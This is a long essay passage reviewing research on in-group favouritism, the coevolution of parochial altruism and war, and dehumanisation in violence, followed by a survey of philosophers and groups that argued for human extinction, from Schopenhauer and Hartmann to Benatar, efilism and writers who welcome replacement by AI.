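Around 1970 Henri Tajfel, a psychologist at the University of Bristol who had lost most of his family in the Holocaust, set out to find how little it takes for members of a group to discriminate. He planned to start with meaningless groups and add features, such as a conflict, until discrimination appeared, but people discriminated even in the meaningless groups.

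Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments* describes the first experiment, which involved 64 schoolboys aged 14 and 15. The boys estimated how many dots they saw on a screen. The researchers told them they were being grouped by their estimates, but assigned the groups at random. Each boy then sat alone and divided small sums of money between two other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups. He could never give money to himself. He usually divided the money about evenly between boys from the same group, but when only one of them was from his own group, he usually gave that boy more.

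In another experiment, described in Age of the Sage's *social identity theory, henri tajfel, john turner*, Tajfel put 48 boys into a "Klee group" and a "Kandinsky group". The boys thought their group depended on which painter's pictures they preferred, but the assignment was again random. This time Tajfel designed the options for awarding points to show what the boys were trying to achieve. One set ran from 7 points for a boy in the chooser's own group and 1 for a boy in the other, through 13 points each, to 19 for his own group and 25 for the other. The last option gave the most points to his own group and to the two groups combined, but many boys gave up points for their own group to keep it ahead of the other.

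Tajfel and his colleague John Turner later explained this favouritism with social identity theory. They argued that people base part of their self-esteem on the groups they belong to, and so want those groups to compare well with others. The Japanese psychologist Toshio Yamagishi argued instead that people do favours for members of their own group because they expect favours from them. In 1993 he and his colleagues told some participants that they would receive a fixed payment whatever the others decided, and the favouritism disappeared. If Yamagishi was right, the boys in Bristol may have favoured their own group less because of a shared taste for Klee or Kandinsky than because they hoped its members would give them more money.

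In either case, the boys were only deciding who got more of something good. In *The Psychology of Prejudice* (1999), Marilynn Brewer cites later experiments in which participants had to share out costs or other unpleasant outcomes. The bias towards their own group almost vanished. People seem much less willing to hurt outsiders than to give them a smaller share.

### Helping one's own group without harming others

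The American sociologist William Graham Sumner wrote in 1906 that loyalty within a group and hatred of outsiders "all grow together". Brewer argues that they are separate. In the 1970s she and Donald Campbell studied 30 ethnic groups in East Africa, and almost all rated themselves as more honest, friendly and trustworthy than everyone else. But there was almost no correlation between how highly a group rated itself and how much distance it kept from others.

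These motives are hard to separate in a real conflict, because a soldier who fights usually helps his own side and harms the other by the same act. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation*, designed a game to separate them. Two teams of three play against each other, and each player receives ten tokens to keep or contribute. The table shows how each token affects everyone's money.

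| What the player does with the token | The player | Each of two teammates | Each of three opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Puts it in the harmless pool | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Puts it in the harmful pool | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Both pools cost the player the same and help the team equally, so the only reason to choose the harmful one is to leave the opponents worse off. Players put about 30% of their tokens into the harmful pool when it was the only one, but about 6% when they also had the harmless one. Halevy, Ori Weisel and Gary Bornstein later had teams play many rounds, and the harmful pool remained unpopular even among teams that had started with a series of rounds in which it was the only pool.

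Strangers in a laboratory have little reason to hate each other, so Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, repeated the experiment with 395 fans of four German football clubs. Each fan had €40 to keep or contribute to a pool. When fans could choose between a pool that helped their own team harmlessly and one that harmed the other team, 56% chose to help and 23% chose to harm. The rate of harm was much higher than in the laboratory, but it was no higher between fans of bitter rivals such as Dortmund and Schalke than between two teams of fans of the same club. This suggests that some of the harm came from competitiveness, or from misunderstanding the game, rather than hatred.

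Weisel and Böhm also tested a version in which contributors could either help only their own team or help both teams at no extra cost. Rivalry had a large effect in this version, and 60% of the fans who faced their club's main rival helped only their own team. Refusing to help people can do as much damage as harming them, but people seem to find it much easier. Brewer similarly thinks that everyday racism often consists of a lack of sympathy and trust towards outsiders rather than active dislike.

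The most worrying result came from a second study, with 1,550 German students who supported mainstream political parties. Some of them played against supporters of the National Democratic Party, a far-right party that the students considered morally wrong. About half of those who contributed chose to harm these opponents, and 85% refused to help them when helping was free. Weisel and Böhm reasonably take the first figure as a sign that people are reluctant to harm even opponents they find immoral, but it also means that moral disapproval made people more willing to do harm when ordinary rivalry did not.

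### What turns loyalty into hostility

Brewer thinks moral superiority is one of several ways that loyalty to one's own group can turn into hatred of outsiders. A group that regards its own customs as the only right ones will tend to despise people who live differently. Contempt alone makes people avoid each other, and two groups can despise each other for generations without fighting. Contempt becomes dangerous when the groups can no longer stay apart, for example because of integration or a change in who has influence.

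Perceived threat can also turn people against outsiders. Brewer cites a study of Black South Africans by John Duckitt and Thobi Mphuthing, who found that those who identified most strongly with their group also had more negative attitudes towards Afrikaners, the group most associated with apartheid. Their identification was unrelated to their attitudes towards English-speaking whites or whites in general. Attachment to one's own group was linked to hostility only towards the people who seemed to threaten it. This fits the way perpetrators of mass killing nearly always describe their victims as dangerous.

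Brewer argues that having a common enemy or a common goal can make relations between two groups worse. Members of one group trust each other automatically, but two groups that depend on each other have to risk trusting each other, and each may expect the other to cheat. If they already fear or despise each other, they may react to a shared danger by looking for a scapegoat. Political leaders can use these tendencies, because appealing to the group's interests sounds more respectable than appealing to their own.

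Brewer also accepts that many of the most virulent forms of racism are probably hostility towards outsiders rather than favouritism towards one's own group. Her evidence is mostly about ordinary people in ordinary circumstances, so it applies more to those who tolerate a genocide than to those who plan one.

### How kindness and hostility could have evolved together

If loyalty and hostility are separate, why humans have so much of both is a puzzle, because each seems to be an evolutionary disadvantage. People who make sacrifices for others leave more resources to those who don't, and people who are hostile to strangers miss out on trade and alliances. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) proposed that each trait could have survived because of the other. They call the combination parochial altruism, meaning a willingness to make sacrifices for one's own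 group together with hostility towards outsiders. The general idea goes back to Darwin, as Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016) note in *Parochial Altruism*, but Choi and Bowles modelled it in a computer simulation.

The simulated people live in 20 groups of 26 and inherit two traits. They are either altruistic or not, and either parochial (hostile to outsiders) or tolerant.

| Type | Pays to help the group | Gains from peaceful contact with other groups | Fights in wars |
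|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parochial non-altruist | No | No | No |
| Tolerant non-altruist | No | Yes | No |

Within the group, each altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members share equally. The group gains overall, but the altruist gets back less than 0.001. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains 0.001 from every tolerant person in the other group, up to a maximum of 0.026. People with higher payoffs have more children. Without war, tolerant non-altruists do best because they give up nothing and benefit from both help and trade.

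War can reverse this. Choi and Bowles (2007) set out the steps in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*. In every generation each group meets another, and the more parochial people there are, the more likely the meeting is to turn hostile. A hostile meeting leads to war with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists, because evenly matched groups avoid fighting. If parochial altruists make up 70% of one group and 40% of the other, a hostile meeting has a 30% chance of leading to war. The stronger group then has a 65% chance of winning, and otherwise the war ends in a draw. Each fighter on either side has a 14% chance of dying. If the stronger group wins, each remaining member of the losing group has a 75% chance of being killed, and the winners' children take the place of the dead.

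Neither altruism nor parochialism can spread alone in this model. Tolerant altruists make sacrifices to help their group but never fight for it, so they have fewer children than the non-altruists around them and no victories to make up for the difference. Parochial non-altruists give up the benefits of trade and won't risk their lives in the wars they help to start. Even a parochial altruist would usually have more children by switching to another type. The combination still spreads because groups with many parochial altruists tend to fight groups with fewer, and to replace them when they win.

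Choi and Bowles simulated a population for 50,000 generations, starting with only tolerant non-altruists. The population spent most of the time in one of two conditions. In the peaceful one, parochial altruists made up about 4% of the population and 24% of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike one, they made up two thirds of the population and three quarters of meetings were hostile. Random events occasionally moved the population from one condition to the other, sometimes in fewer than 200 generations (about 5,000 years). Larger groups and more migration reduced the differences between groups, which made parochial altruists rarer.

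The simulation shows that the two traits could have evolved together, but not that they did. Choi and Bowles say there is no evidence that the genes in their model exist. They also say that teaching can easily redirect or override hostility to outsiders, so the model does not imply that modern humans are bound to be warlike.

The experiments on group loyalty are only partly a problem for the theory. Brewer's finding that loyalty and hostility are uncorrelated is compatible with it, because the model predicts that most people in a warlike population will have both traits but does not require the kindest people to be the most hostile. The theory has more trouble explaining why so few players use the harmful pool when hurting the other team costs them nothing extra. A defender could reply that the hostility evolved for situations that feel like war, unlike a game about small sums of money.

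### How common was prehistoric war?

The theory also depends on how often early humans killed each other in wars between groups. In the warlike condition of the simulation, 3.6% of the population die in war in each generation. Choi and Bowles compare this with an estimate, based on archaeology and studies of hunter-gatherers, that is more than three times as high. Even if that estimate is somewhat too high, the real rate would still be above the simulation's.

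Other researchers think it is much too high. In 2013 the anthropologists Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 killings recorded in 21 societies of nomadic foragers. More than half had a single killer, and most arose from personal quarrels, family disputes, accidents or executions within the group. In their view, these societies had a good deal of murder but little war. The same year, Jonathan Haas and Matthew Piscitelli reviewed published reports on more than 2,900 skeletons over 10,000 years old and found hardly any signs of violence outside one cemetery, Jebel Sahaba in Sudan.

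But some of the evidence for early violence between groups is hard to dismiss. Many of the dead at Jebel Sahaba, who lived more than 13,000 years ago, have wounds from arrows or spears, and some had survived earlier attacks. At Nataruk in Kenya, archaeologists found the remains of at least 27 people from about 10,000 years ago, several of whom had died from arrow wounds or blows to the head. Spears and clubs can kill without marking bone, so researchers who rely on skeletons will undercount violent deaths. Studies of recent foragers have the opposite problem, because many of these societies were already in conflict with settlers or neighbouring farmers when anthropologists first described them.

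Richard Wrangham, who studies chimpanzees, gives altruism a smaller role in his account of early killing. Male chimpanzees usually attack a neighbour when they greatly outnumber him, so the attackers run very little risk. If human raiders mostly ambushed people in the same way, they did not need to be particularly self-sacrificing, and a 14% death rate among fighters would be too high for most raids. Nobody has good enough evidence from the period to choose confidently between these accounts.

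### The case that dehumanisation removes restraint

Evolutionary models might explain why people are ready to fight outsiders, but not what goes on in the mind of someone who kills a defenceless outsider. The best-known explanation is dehumanisation, which means seeing or describing people as less than fully human. In the 1970s the psychologists Herbert Kelman and Albert Bandura argued that people normally feel a moral inhibition against hurting other humans, and that dehumanising victims removes it.

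In Bandura's experiment, published in 1975, students thought they were giving electric shocks to groups of people who made bad decisions. Some students had overheard an assistant describe the group as "an animalistic, rotten bunch", and they chose stronger shocks than students who had heard the group praised. This suggests that people are more willing to hurt those they see as less than human, but the students may also have been reacting to the word "rotten", which means only that the group was bad.

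In 2006, the psychologist Nick Haslam distinguished two kinds of dehumanisation. People may regard others as animals who lack self-control and refinement, or as machines without warmth or feeling. Nour Kteily and his colleagues later developed the most widely used measure of explicit dehumanisation. They show participants the "Ascent of Man" picture, in which five figures progress from an ape-like ancestor on all fours to an upright human, and ask how "evolved" various groups are. In the first studies, published in 2015, Americans on average rated Muslims more than ten points below Americans on a 100-point scale.

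### The case that killers want a human victim

Alan Fiske and Tage Rai argued in *Virtuous Violence* (2014) that most violence is morally motivated, meaning that the people who commit it feel that it is right, and often that it is their duty, even if everyone else finds it appalling. A man who kills his sister for dishonouring the family sees her as human, since an animal could not dishonour anyone. Anger at traitors also makes sense only if they had a choice. If Fiske and Rai are right, killers have less restraint to overcome than Bandura thought, because their own morality motivates them to kill.

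The cruelty of many killers suggests that they recognize their victims as people with thoughts and feelings. They humiliate their victims, make them watch one another suffer or put them on trial. Someone who regarded the victims as objects would be indifferent to their pain and would have no reason to do any of this.

Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) tested the idea in five online experiments with Americans, reported in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*. They called violence "instrumental" when the attacker harms someone to get something else, and "moral" when the attacker thinks the victim deserves it. They measured dehumanisation by asking participants how capable the victims were of planning, feeling pain, loving and hating.

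The first two experiments were surveys. In the first, of 187 people, those who attributed less of a mind to sweatshop workers and laboratory animals were more willing to accept sweatshops and animal testing. But how much of a mind people attributed to murderers and enemy soldiers was unrelated to their support for executing or killing them. The second survey asked 101 people about American drone strikes. Participants who thought about the Iraqi civilians killed in the strikes approved of the strikes more if they attributed less of a mind to the civilians. Among participants who thought about the terrorists, how much of a mind they attributed to the terrorists made no significant difference to their approval.

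In the third experiment, 363 people imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Some read only that he was a man, while others read that he was a 29-year-old named John who was ambitious and imaginative but insecure. The table shows their average willingness on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Reason for breaking his thumb | Described only as "a man" | Described as John |
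|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 4.64 | 3.90 |
| His immoral behaviour | 4.04 | 4.13 |

The details about John protected him only from people who wanted the money. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the theory depends on the description having a different effect for the two motives, and that difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.086). Calling someone "a man" also leaves him anonymous without denying that he is human, so it is much milder than calling him a cockroach.

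The last two experiments tested the reverse, whether imagining harm changes how people see the victim. Participants who imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin for $10 attributed less of a mind to him than those who imagined no harm, but imagining the pinprick as punishment for an evil person did not have this effect. When the evil person was asleep, and so seemed to have less of a mind to begin with, imagining the punishment made participants attribute more of a mind to him. This supports the theory because it suggests that people who want to punish someone need him to be able to understand the punishment.

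Genocide is far more extreme than a pinprick, but Rai and his colleagues suggest how their results might apply to it. They argue that when Nazis compared Jews to rats, the main effect may have been to weaken the German public's sympathy for the victims rather than to increase Nazi officials' hatred. A mass killing requires some eager participants and many more people who do nothing. The same propaganda could make the participants morally angry and the bystanders indifferent.

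### Words about Jews in Nazi propaganda

Most research on dehumanisation relies on surveys, but Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, looked for signs of it in a real genocide. They used a computer program to count words for mental states in English translations of passages about Jews from 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda published between 1927 and 1945. They counted words about experience, such as "hurt" and "enjoy", separately from words about agency, such as "plan" and "think".

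Words about experience became less frequent in these passages until July 1941, which the researchers treat as the start of the Holocaust. In the same documents, such words became more frequent in passages that were not about Jews. This fits the idea that propagandists gradually stopped presenting Jews as people with feelings, which would have made it easier not to care about them.

After July 1941, the propagandists used words about agency more often when writing about Jews, particularly words for planning and evil intentions. The researchers suggest that the propagandists had moved from dehumanising Jews to demonising them, presenting them as clever and wicked. But agency words increased by almost the same amount in passages about other subjects, so at least part of the change may reflect a wartime shift in how the propagandists wrote about everything.

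The researchers describe their results as suggestive. Only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyse, most of the missing months were before the Holocaust, and one person selected all the passages. The researchers also found that words about health and purity became more common in the years before the killing began. Purity is a moral idea as well as a medical one. *The (moral) language of hate* (2023), which also analyses Nazi propaganda, reports that hateful and moral language tend to occur together. So the same texts contain some evidence for both sides of the debate.

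### Is dehumanisation just strong dislike?

The psychologist Harriet Over went further in 2021 and questioned whether killers dehumanise their victims at all. She noted that propaganda comparing people to rats also calls them criminals and traitors, which only humans can be. People who make such comparisons may be choosing the worst insult they can think of, and an insult works best on a human being, who can feel degraded by it.

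In a later study, *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* (2023), Over and Florence Enock attributed the effect of animal insults to how undesirable they make a group seem. People tend to see a group called by an animal's name as corrupt or arrogant, which are human faults. If Over is right, Kteily's "Ascent of Man" scale may mostly measure how much people dislike a group.

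Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) set out the main replies in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*. One is that people can dehumanise a group without disliking it. Some European colonisers apparently felt warmly towards indigenous peoples but thought these peoples had no rational soul. People can also dislike a powerful group but rate it as at least as human as their own. Another reply is that people who dehumanise others see humanity as a matter of degree. A committed Nazi could accept that Jews were biologically human and capable of treason, but believe they lacked the moral qualities of true human beings.

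Landry and his colleagues then tested whether dehumanisation matters apart from dislike. They combined earlier studies totalling 128,022 participants, and surveyed another 3,773 people about conflicts within India, within the United States, between Russia and Ukraine, and between Israelis and Palestinians. They concluded that people often mean dehumanising answers literally, and that such answers are strongly linked to support for violence even among people who dislike a group equally. In an experiment with 753 Americans, they also found that dehumanisation can increase support for violence.

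This is the strongest evidence so far that dehumanisation is more than an insult. But the surveys cannot show whether dehumanisation came before support for violence, and people who already support a war may dehumanise the enemy to feel better about it. All three parts of the research also measured only support for violence, which is much easier to express than to act on. The results may apply mainly to the public whose approval or indifference a government needs, as Rai and his colleagues suggested about the Nazis.

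The 2017 and 2025 results could both be correct, because the two teams measured different things. Rai and his colleagues asked whether people think their victims have minds, while Landry and his colleagues asked whether people rank them as fully human. Someone can believe that his victims think, plan and suffer, and still place them below humanity because he considers them evil. The Taiping rebels seem to have seen the Manchus this way, as demons who had intentions and so could be guilty, but who were owed no mercy.

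## Who has argued that all of humanity should end?

People who want all of humanity to end cannot say that their own group will benefit, so they have to name another beneficiary. Some have named God or the human soul, others the children who would never suffer, and others the rest of nature. Most of these people were philosophers or environmentalists with few followers, and nearly all wanted people to stop having children rather than to kill anyone.

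### Religious teachings against having children

Some early Christian and Gnostic teachers believed that an inferior or evil power had made the material world, and that each birth trapped another soul in it. Irenaeus, a second-century bishop, accused the Gnostic Saturninus of teaching that marriage and procreation came from Satan. The Manichaeans, who followed the third-century prophet Mani, thought that having children kept particles of divine light imprisoned in flesh. Medieval churchmen reported similar beliefs among the Cathars. Much of this evidence comes from the groups' opponents, who had reason to make them sound monstrous.

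In practice, neither the Manichaeans nor the Cathars expected everyone to be celibate. Among the Cathars, only the "perfects", perhaps a thousand people at a time, gave up sex completely. Ordinary believers married and had children, and many took the final vows only on their deathbeds.

Augustine, a former Manichaean, responded in a work on marriage from about 401 to critics of celibacy who asked what would become of the human race if everyone abstained from sex. He wished everyone would, because the City of God would fill up sooner and the world would end sooner. He still regarded marriage as good, and he expected the saved to live forever. Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, points out in The Conversation that the proposal is much less attractive to anyone who doesn't believe in an afterlife. Mantella, in *La dictadura del futuro*, dates the idea that humans could disappear completely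 and for good only to about the nineteenth century.

### From Schopenhauer to the end of the universe

Arthur Schopenhauer was probably the first to recommend human extinction purely as a way to end suffering, according to Moynihan. In *The World as Will and Representation* (1819) he argued that a blind, restless will drives every living thing. People suffer while they want something, and once they have it they soon get bored or want something else. He admired ascetics who had stopped wanting, and saw chastity as their first step. If everyone were chaste, he wrote, "the human race would die out". He rejected suicide as a solution because he thought people who kill themselves still want life and object only to the one they have.

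Animals would go on suffering after the last human died, but Schopenhauer thought that the less conscious animals would vanish along with human brains, because he believed that the external world exists only for a mind that perceives it. Moynihan notes that even if this were true, the plan would fail if there were intelligent beings on other planets.

In *Philosophy of the Unconscious* (1869), Eduard von Hartmann argued that if humans merely died out, another self-conscious species would eventually evolve on Earth and the misery would start again. He also believed that there was life on other planets, most of it too unintelligent to end its own misery. He concluded that humanity had a duty to "cause the whole kosmos to disappear". Beings elsewhere might succeed if humans failed, but he thought so few planets could support intelligent life that humans might be the only ones able to do it.

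Hartmann was vague about how anyone could abolish the universe. He thought people would first have to unite, give up their illusions about happiness and freely make the decision together, though animals and any inhabitants of other planets would have had no say. He hinted that future discoveries would help. In the meantime he wanted his readers to get on with ordinary life, because only an advanced civilisation would be capable of ending the universe. His book went through many editions, but it produced no movement that tried to carry out the plan.

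His contemporary Philipp Mainländer thought that everyone should refuse to have children and that some people might also choose suicide (Torres 2025, *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*). Mainländer killed himself at 34, after publishing his main work.

### Ulrich Horstmann and the bomb

In 1983 Ulrich Horstmann, a German scholar of English literature, published *Das Untier*, which welcomed nuclear war as the proper end of human history. *Untier* means "monster", and it was his word for the human being. He asked readers to look at their own species without loyalty or affection, as an astronaut who can never return might look at the Earth. From that distance, he wrote, history was one long slaughter, and both the arms race and the peace marches concealed an agreement to finish it "without scruples and without survivors".

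Like Hartmann, he worried about the creatures that would be left behind. He thought existing weapons could probably exterminate humans, but that it would be selfish to escape suffering and leave the deer, the dolphins and the ants to endure it. He therefore recommended waiting one more generation, until scientists had developed weapons that could destroy all life on the planet.

Readers have argued ever since about whether he meant it. Neuhaus (2023), in *Nach der Apokalypse*, reports that most readers with some knowledge of philosophy and literature decided the book was a satire meant to shake people awake. The timing supports this reading, because NATO was about to station new nuclear missiles in West Germany and the peace movement was at its height. The style also supports it, as in the scene where the last man raises his hands over the burnt animals, blesses them and dies in peace.

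On the other hand, Horstmann wrote in the book that most people would mistake thinking like his for caricature or satire, though a satirist could have written that in character too. In an interview with Engler (2006), *Ulrich Horstmann und seine literarische Wehrpflicht*, Horstmann said he thought his pessimism was inborn and complained that critics had often treated him as a warmonger. He also joked about his website, which gave 2004 as the year of his death.

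Horstmann's pessimism seems sincere, but his enthusiasm for bombs is much harder to take literally. Even read literally, *Das Untier* offers no plan, because Horstmann thought that no philosophy could influence events and that the arms race would end humanity by itself. A leading publisher reprinted the book in 1985, and Horstmann won the Kleist Prize, a major German literary award, in 1988. He later called the book both successful and ruinous, according to Mueller's *Bibliografie zu Ulrich Horstmann* (2026). It won him some loyal readers, but nobody founded a movement on it.

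### Groups that put nature first

Environmentalists who want humanity to end, or at least to shrink drastically, usually base their case on the damage humans do to other species. Les Knight, a supply teacher in Oregon, gave the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement its name in 1991. Its slogan is "May we live long and die out". Knight argues that even people who learned to live sustainably could return to their old habits, so other species will be safe only when there are no humans left. He wants people to stop having children through contraception and willpower, and he rejects compulsory birth control and mass suicide.

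Knight says that millions of people belong to the movement, but he counts everyone who agrees with him. Its mailing list had just under 400 subscribers in 1995 and 230 in 2001. The psychologist James Ormrod, who studied the group, found that some people who considered themselves members agreed with Knight about having fewer children but did not want humans to die out.

The Church of Euthanasia, which Chris Korda and Robert Kimberk founded in Boston in 1992, is partly a religion and partly a performance. Its only commandment is "Thou shalt not procreate", and its four "pillars" are suicide, abortion, sodomy and cannibalism of people who are already dead. The founders compared their methods to those of the Dadaists, artists who used absurdity to attack a world they found absurd. They rejected murder and any compulsion, and said they aimed to restore a balance between humans and other species,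 which does not obviously require human extinction. The church claimed hundreds of members at its height. In 2003, a woman in Missouri killed herself using instructions from the group.

Pentti Linkola, who died in 2020, wanted a much smaller human population to survive under a strict government. He compared the Earth to an overloaded lifeboat and argued that people who loved life would cut off the hands of those clinging to the sides. Linkola had many readers in Finland and later gained admirers on the far right abroad, but he never led a party. The foundation he started in 1995 buys old forests to protect them.

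The tiny Gaia Liberation Front went furthest, proposing to kill everyone with engineered viruses. According to Torres, it called the human species a "cancer" and urged a single person or a small group to act alone. Its reasoning resembles the usual case for killing an out-group, but treats the whole species as the enemy. The group presented humans as a threat, blamed them collectively and said the rest of nature would benefit. It also ruled out sparing anybody, because survivors could start the damage again. There is no sign that the group ever tried to carry out its proposal.

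### David Benatar's asymmetry

The South African philosopher David Benatar gave antinatalism its most influential defence in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). Sullivan-Bissett's *Better to Return Whence We Came* describes his two main arguments as one from asymmetry and one from the appalling quality of our lives. The first compares a world in which a person exists with one in which that person never does.

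| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good, even though nobody enjoys its absence |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad, because nobody misses it |

Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm. Never existing is clearly better as far as pain is concerned. He denies that pleasure makes existing better, because a person who never exists is not deprived of anything. On his view, never existing therefore has an advantage and no disadvantage, however happy the life would have been.

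Benatar thinks the asymmetry explains several common beliefs. We have a duty not to create people who would be miserable, but no duty to create people who would be happy. It makes sense to decide against having a child for that child's sake, but it is odd to have one for the child's sake. Parents can regret, for their child's sake, that they brought it into a terrible life, but nobody can regret, for the sake of a child who never existed, that it missed a good one. And we are sad about people suffering in a distant country, but we don't mourn the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

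Critics have offered other explanations for these beliefs. One, found in Nintil's *Pollyanna uber alles*, is that we have no duty to create happy people because pregnancy and raising a child are so burdensome. Benatar replies that we would then have such a duty if the burdens disappeared, which he finds implausible. But critics can accept, and many would, that we would then have some reason to create happy people, even if not a strict duty.

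Another objection to the top right of the table is that if nobody exists, it is hard to see for whom the absence of pain is good. Benatar answers that we can judge it by the interests of the person who would otherwise have existed. His critics reply that, by the same standard, the absence of pleasure should count as bad, because that person would have had an interest in pleasure too. Benatar thinks we would then have to regret, for the sake of every happy person who could have existed, that they were never created.

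Some philosophers, including Draper in *Benatar and Beyond*, accept Benatar's asymmetry but deny that it leads to his conclusion. Suppose that a life would contain 80 units of pleasure and 20 of pain. If the absence of the pain is worth 20 and the absence of the pleasure counts for nothing, never existing is worth 20. The life is worth 80 minus 20, or 60, so it is still better to exist.

Benatar rejects this sum because he thinks the 80 units of pleasure give existence no advantage over never existing. He compares Sick, who often falls ill but recovers quickly, with Healthy, who cannot recover quickly but never falls ill. The ability to recover quickly is good for Sick, but Healthy is no worse off without it. The comparison is weak because a quick recovery is valuable only to someone who is ill, whereas most people think pleasure is good in itself.

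His view also has strange consequences for very good lives. Brown quotes his statement that we should be indifferent between a life containing only good and never existing. A painless life with 1,000 units of pleasure is obviously better than a painless life with 10, yet Benatar must say that neither is better than never existing. On his view, adding a single pinprick to the better life would make it worse than never existing. Benatar accepts this but says that no real life is anywhere near this good. In *Still Better Never to Have Been*, Benatar (2012) replied to eight of his critics, including Brown, and kept his conclusion.

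He needs his second argument because the asymmetry could show at most that birth is a harm, and that harm might be tiny. To show that it is large, he argues that pain, frustration and discomfort fill much more of our lives than we notice, and that optimism and selective memory make people overrate their lives. These biases exist, but showing that people are somewhat too cheerful falls far short of showing that nearly all of them are wrong to be glad they were born.

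### The benevolent world-exploder

Negative utilitarians think that reducing suffering is the only moral aim, or takes priority over increasing happiness. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed something similar in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, where he suggested replacing the aim of the greatest happiness with the least avoidable suffering for all. R. N. Smart replied in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) with a thought experiment in which a ruler has a weapon that can kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. If he doesn't use it, the people now alive are certain to suffer at least a little before they die. Using it would reduce suffering, so under negative utilitarianism he would have a duty to do so. Smart called this ruler a "benevolent world-exploder" and thought that a theory with such a consequence must be wrong.

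The table illustrates the choice with invented numbers, averaged over everyone alive. The last row, which is not from Smart, is relevant to one of the replies to him.

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave humanity alone | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| Kill everyone painlessly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill everyone and create happier beings | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |

A strict negative utilitarian looks only at the suffering column and chooses to kill everyone, because 0 is less than 100. They would make the same choice if people had a million units of happiness and one of suffering. An ordinary utilitarian choosing between the first two options would leave humanity alone, because 300 is more than 0.

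Smart admitted that Popper had other principles, including one against tyranny, and that blowing up the world might count as tyrannical. But he thought tyranny is wrong mainly because it leads to misery in the long run, and the explosion would leave no one to suffer. This reply works only for people who judge tyranny by its results. Anyone who thinks a ruler has no right to kill people without their consent can reject the explosion, even if they care about suffering more than anything else.

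Knutsson (2019) notes that the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius made the argument in 1955, against his own view. Knutsson defends negative utilitarianism on the grounds that ordinary utilitarianism has the same problem. If someone could kill everyone and replace them with beings whose total happiness minus suffering was higher, an ordinary utilitarian would have to approve, as the last row of the table shows. A negative utilitarian would refuse that particular exchange because it increases suffering. Knutsson adds that killing to prevent something terrible generally seems less objectionable than killing to produce more happiness.

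Other replies are practical. If only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering, possibly in larger numbers, with nobody left to help them. If all life on Earth died, creatures that suffer might evolve again, as Hartmann feared. People who care about suffering also have good reasons to cooperate with others, who mostly want to live. Some utilitarians add that a decent person should develop a character that rules out mass murder. Knutsson doesn't think this solves the problem, because their theory would still imply that mass murder was right in some cases.

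Knutsson's comparison is fair, but it shows only that both theories have an ugly consequence, not that either can avoid it. The practical replies give negative utilitarians good reasons not to destroy the world in any situation they are likely to face, but they do not make it wrong to use Smart's weapon if it worked perfectly. Knutsson himself would say that there is no happiness to count, because he believes that no experience is better than neutral and that what people call happiness is relief from something worse. Most people will find this hard to believe, because experiences such as falling in love or laughing at a joke seem better than neutral.

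Moynihan argues that world-exploders confuse getting rid of suffering with getting rid of sufferers. He cites the philosopher David Pearce, who hopes that genetic engineering could one day replace pain with different degrees of well-being in both humans and animals. Only intelligent beings could do this, so someone whose first priority is reducing suffering has a reason to want humanity to survive. This argument is strong against Hartmann, who had no workable way of abolishing the universe either. It is weaker against Smart's example, where the weapon is ready and would work at once, while Pearce's project might take centuries or fail.

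### Efilism and promortalism

Efilists combine antinatalism with Hartmann's concern for every creature that can suffer. The American YouTuber Gary Mosher, known as Inmendham, popularised efilism in the early 2010s. Its name comes from "life" spelled backwards. He argues that life creates needs that did not have to exist, and that one creature's pleasure cannot make up for another's agony. Efilists often discuss a red button that would painlessly end all sentient life, which extends the idea of Smart's weapon to animals. Smart expected readers to be appalled, but many efilists say they would press the button.

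Most efilists treat the button that would end all life as a thought experiment, and advocate persuasion and not having children. Their main forum on Reddit had several thousand members. Reddit closed it in 2025, after a man with promortalist views bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California.

Promortalists think that it is better for sentient beings to die sooner than later, which most antinatalists deny. Benatar compares life to a bad film, which may not have been worth going to see but may not be bad enough to leave halfway through. He also thinks that death seriously harms the person who dies, even when it ends a bad life. In 2012 Rafe McGregor and Ema Sullivan-Bissett argued that he cannot consistently reject promortalism, because his arguments imply that death is preferable to continued existence. People who agree with Epicurus that death does not harm the person who dies,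 because the dead no longer exist to be harmed, have a much harder time explaining why a life that was not worth starting is worth continuing.

### Replacement by AI

Some writers would welcome artificial minds replacing humanity. Knutsson quotes the utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, who imagines a sky full of blissful robots and asks why humans should not step down in favour of beings with far better lives. Tännsjö does not seem to have recommended killing anyone to achieve this. Whether he wants humanity to end depends on what "humanity" means. Torres notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined it as intelligent life originating on Earth, and that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count even non-biological descendants as human if they have at least our moral status. On these definitions, humanity could survive the death of every human. Mantella distinguishes the end of the species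 from the end of what we value about it, and thinks some people would see an AI as humanity's "spiritual heir". In the usual sense, Tännsjö does want humanity to end, because no humans would be left. But his reason is nearly the opposite of Hartmann's, since he hopes for more conscious life rather than less.

### Why most of them reject killing

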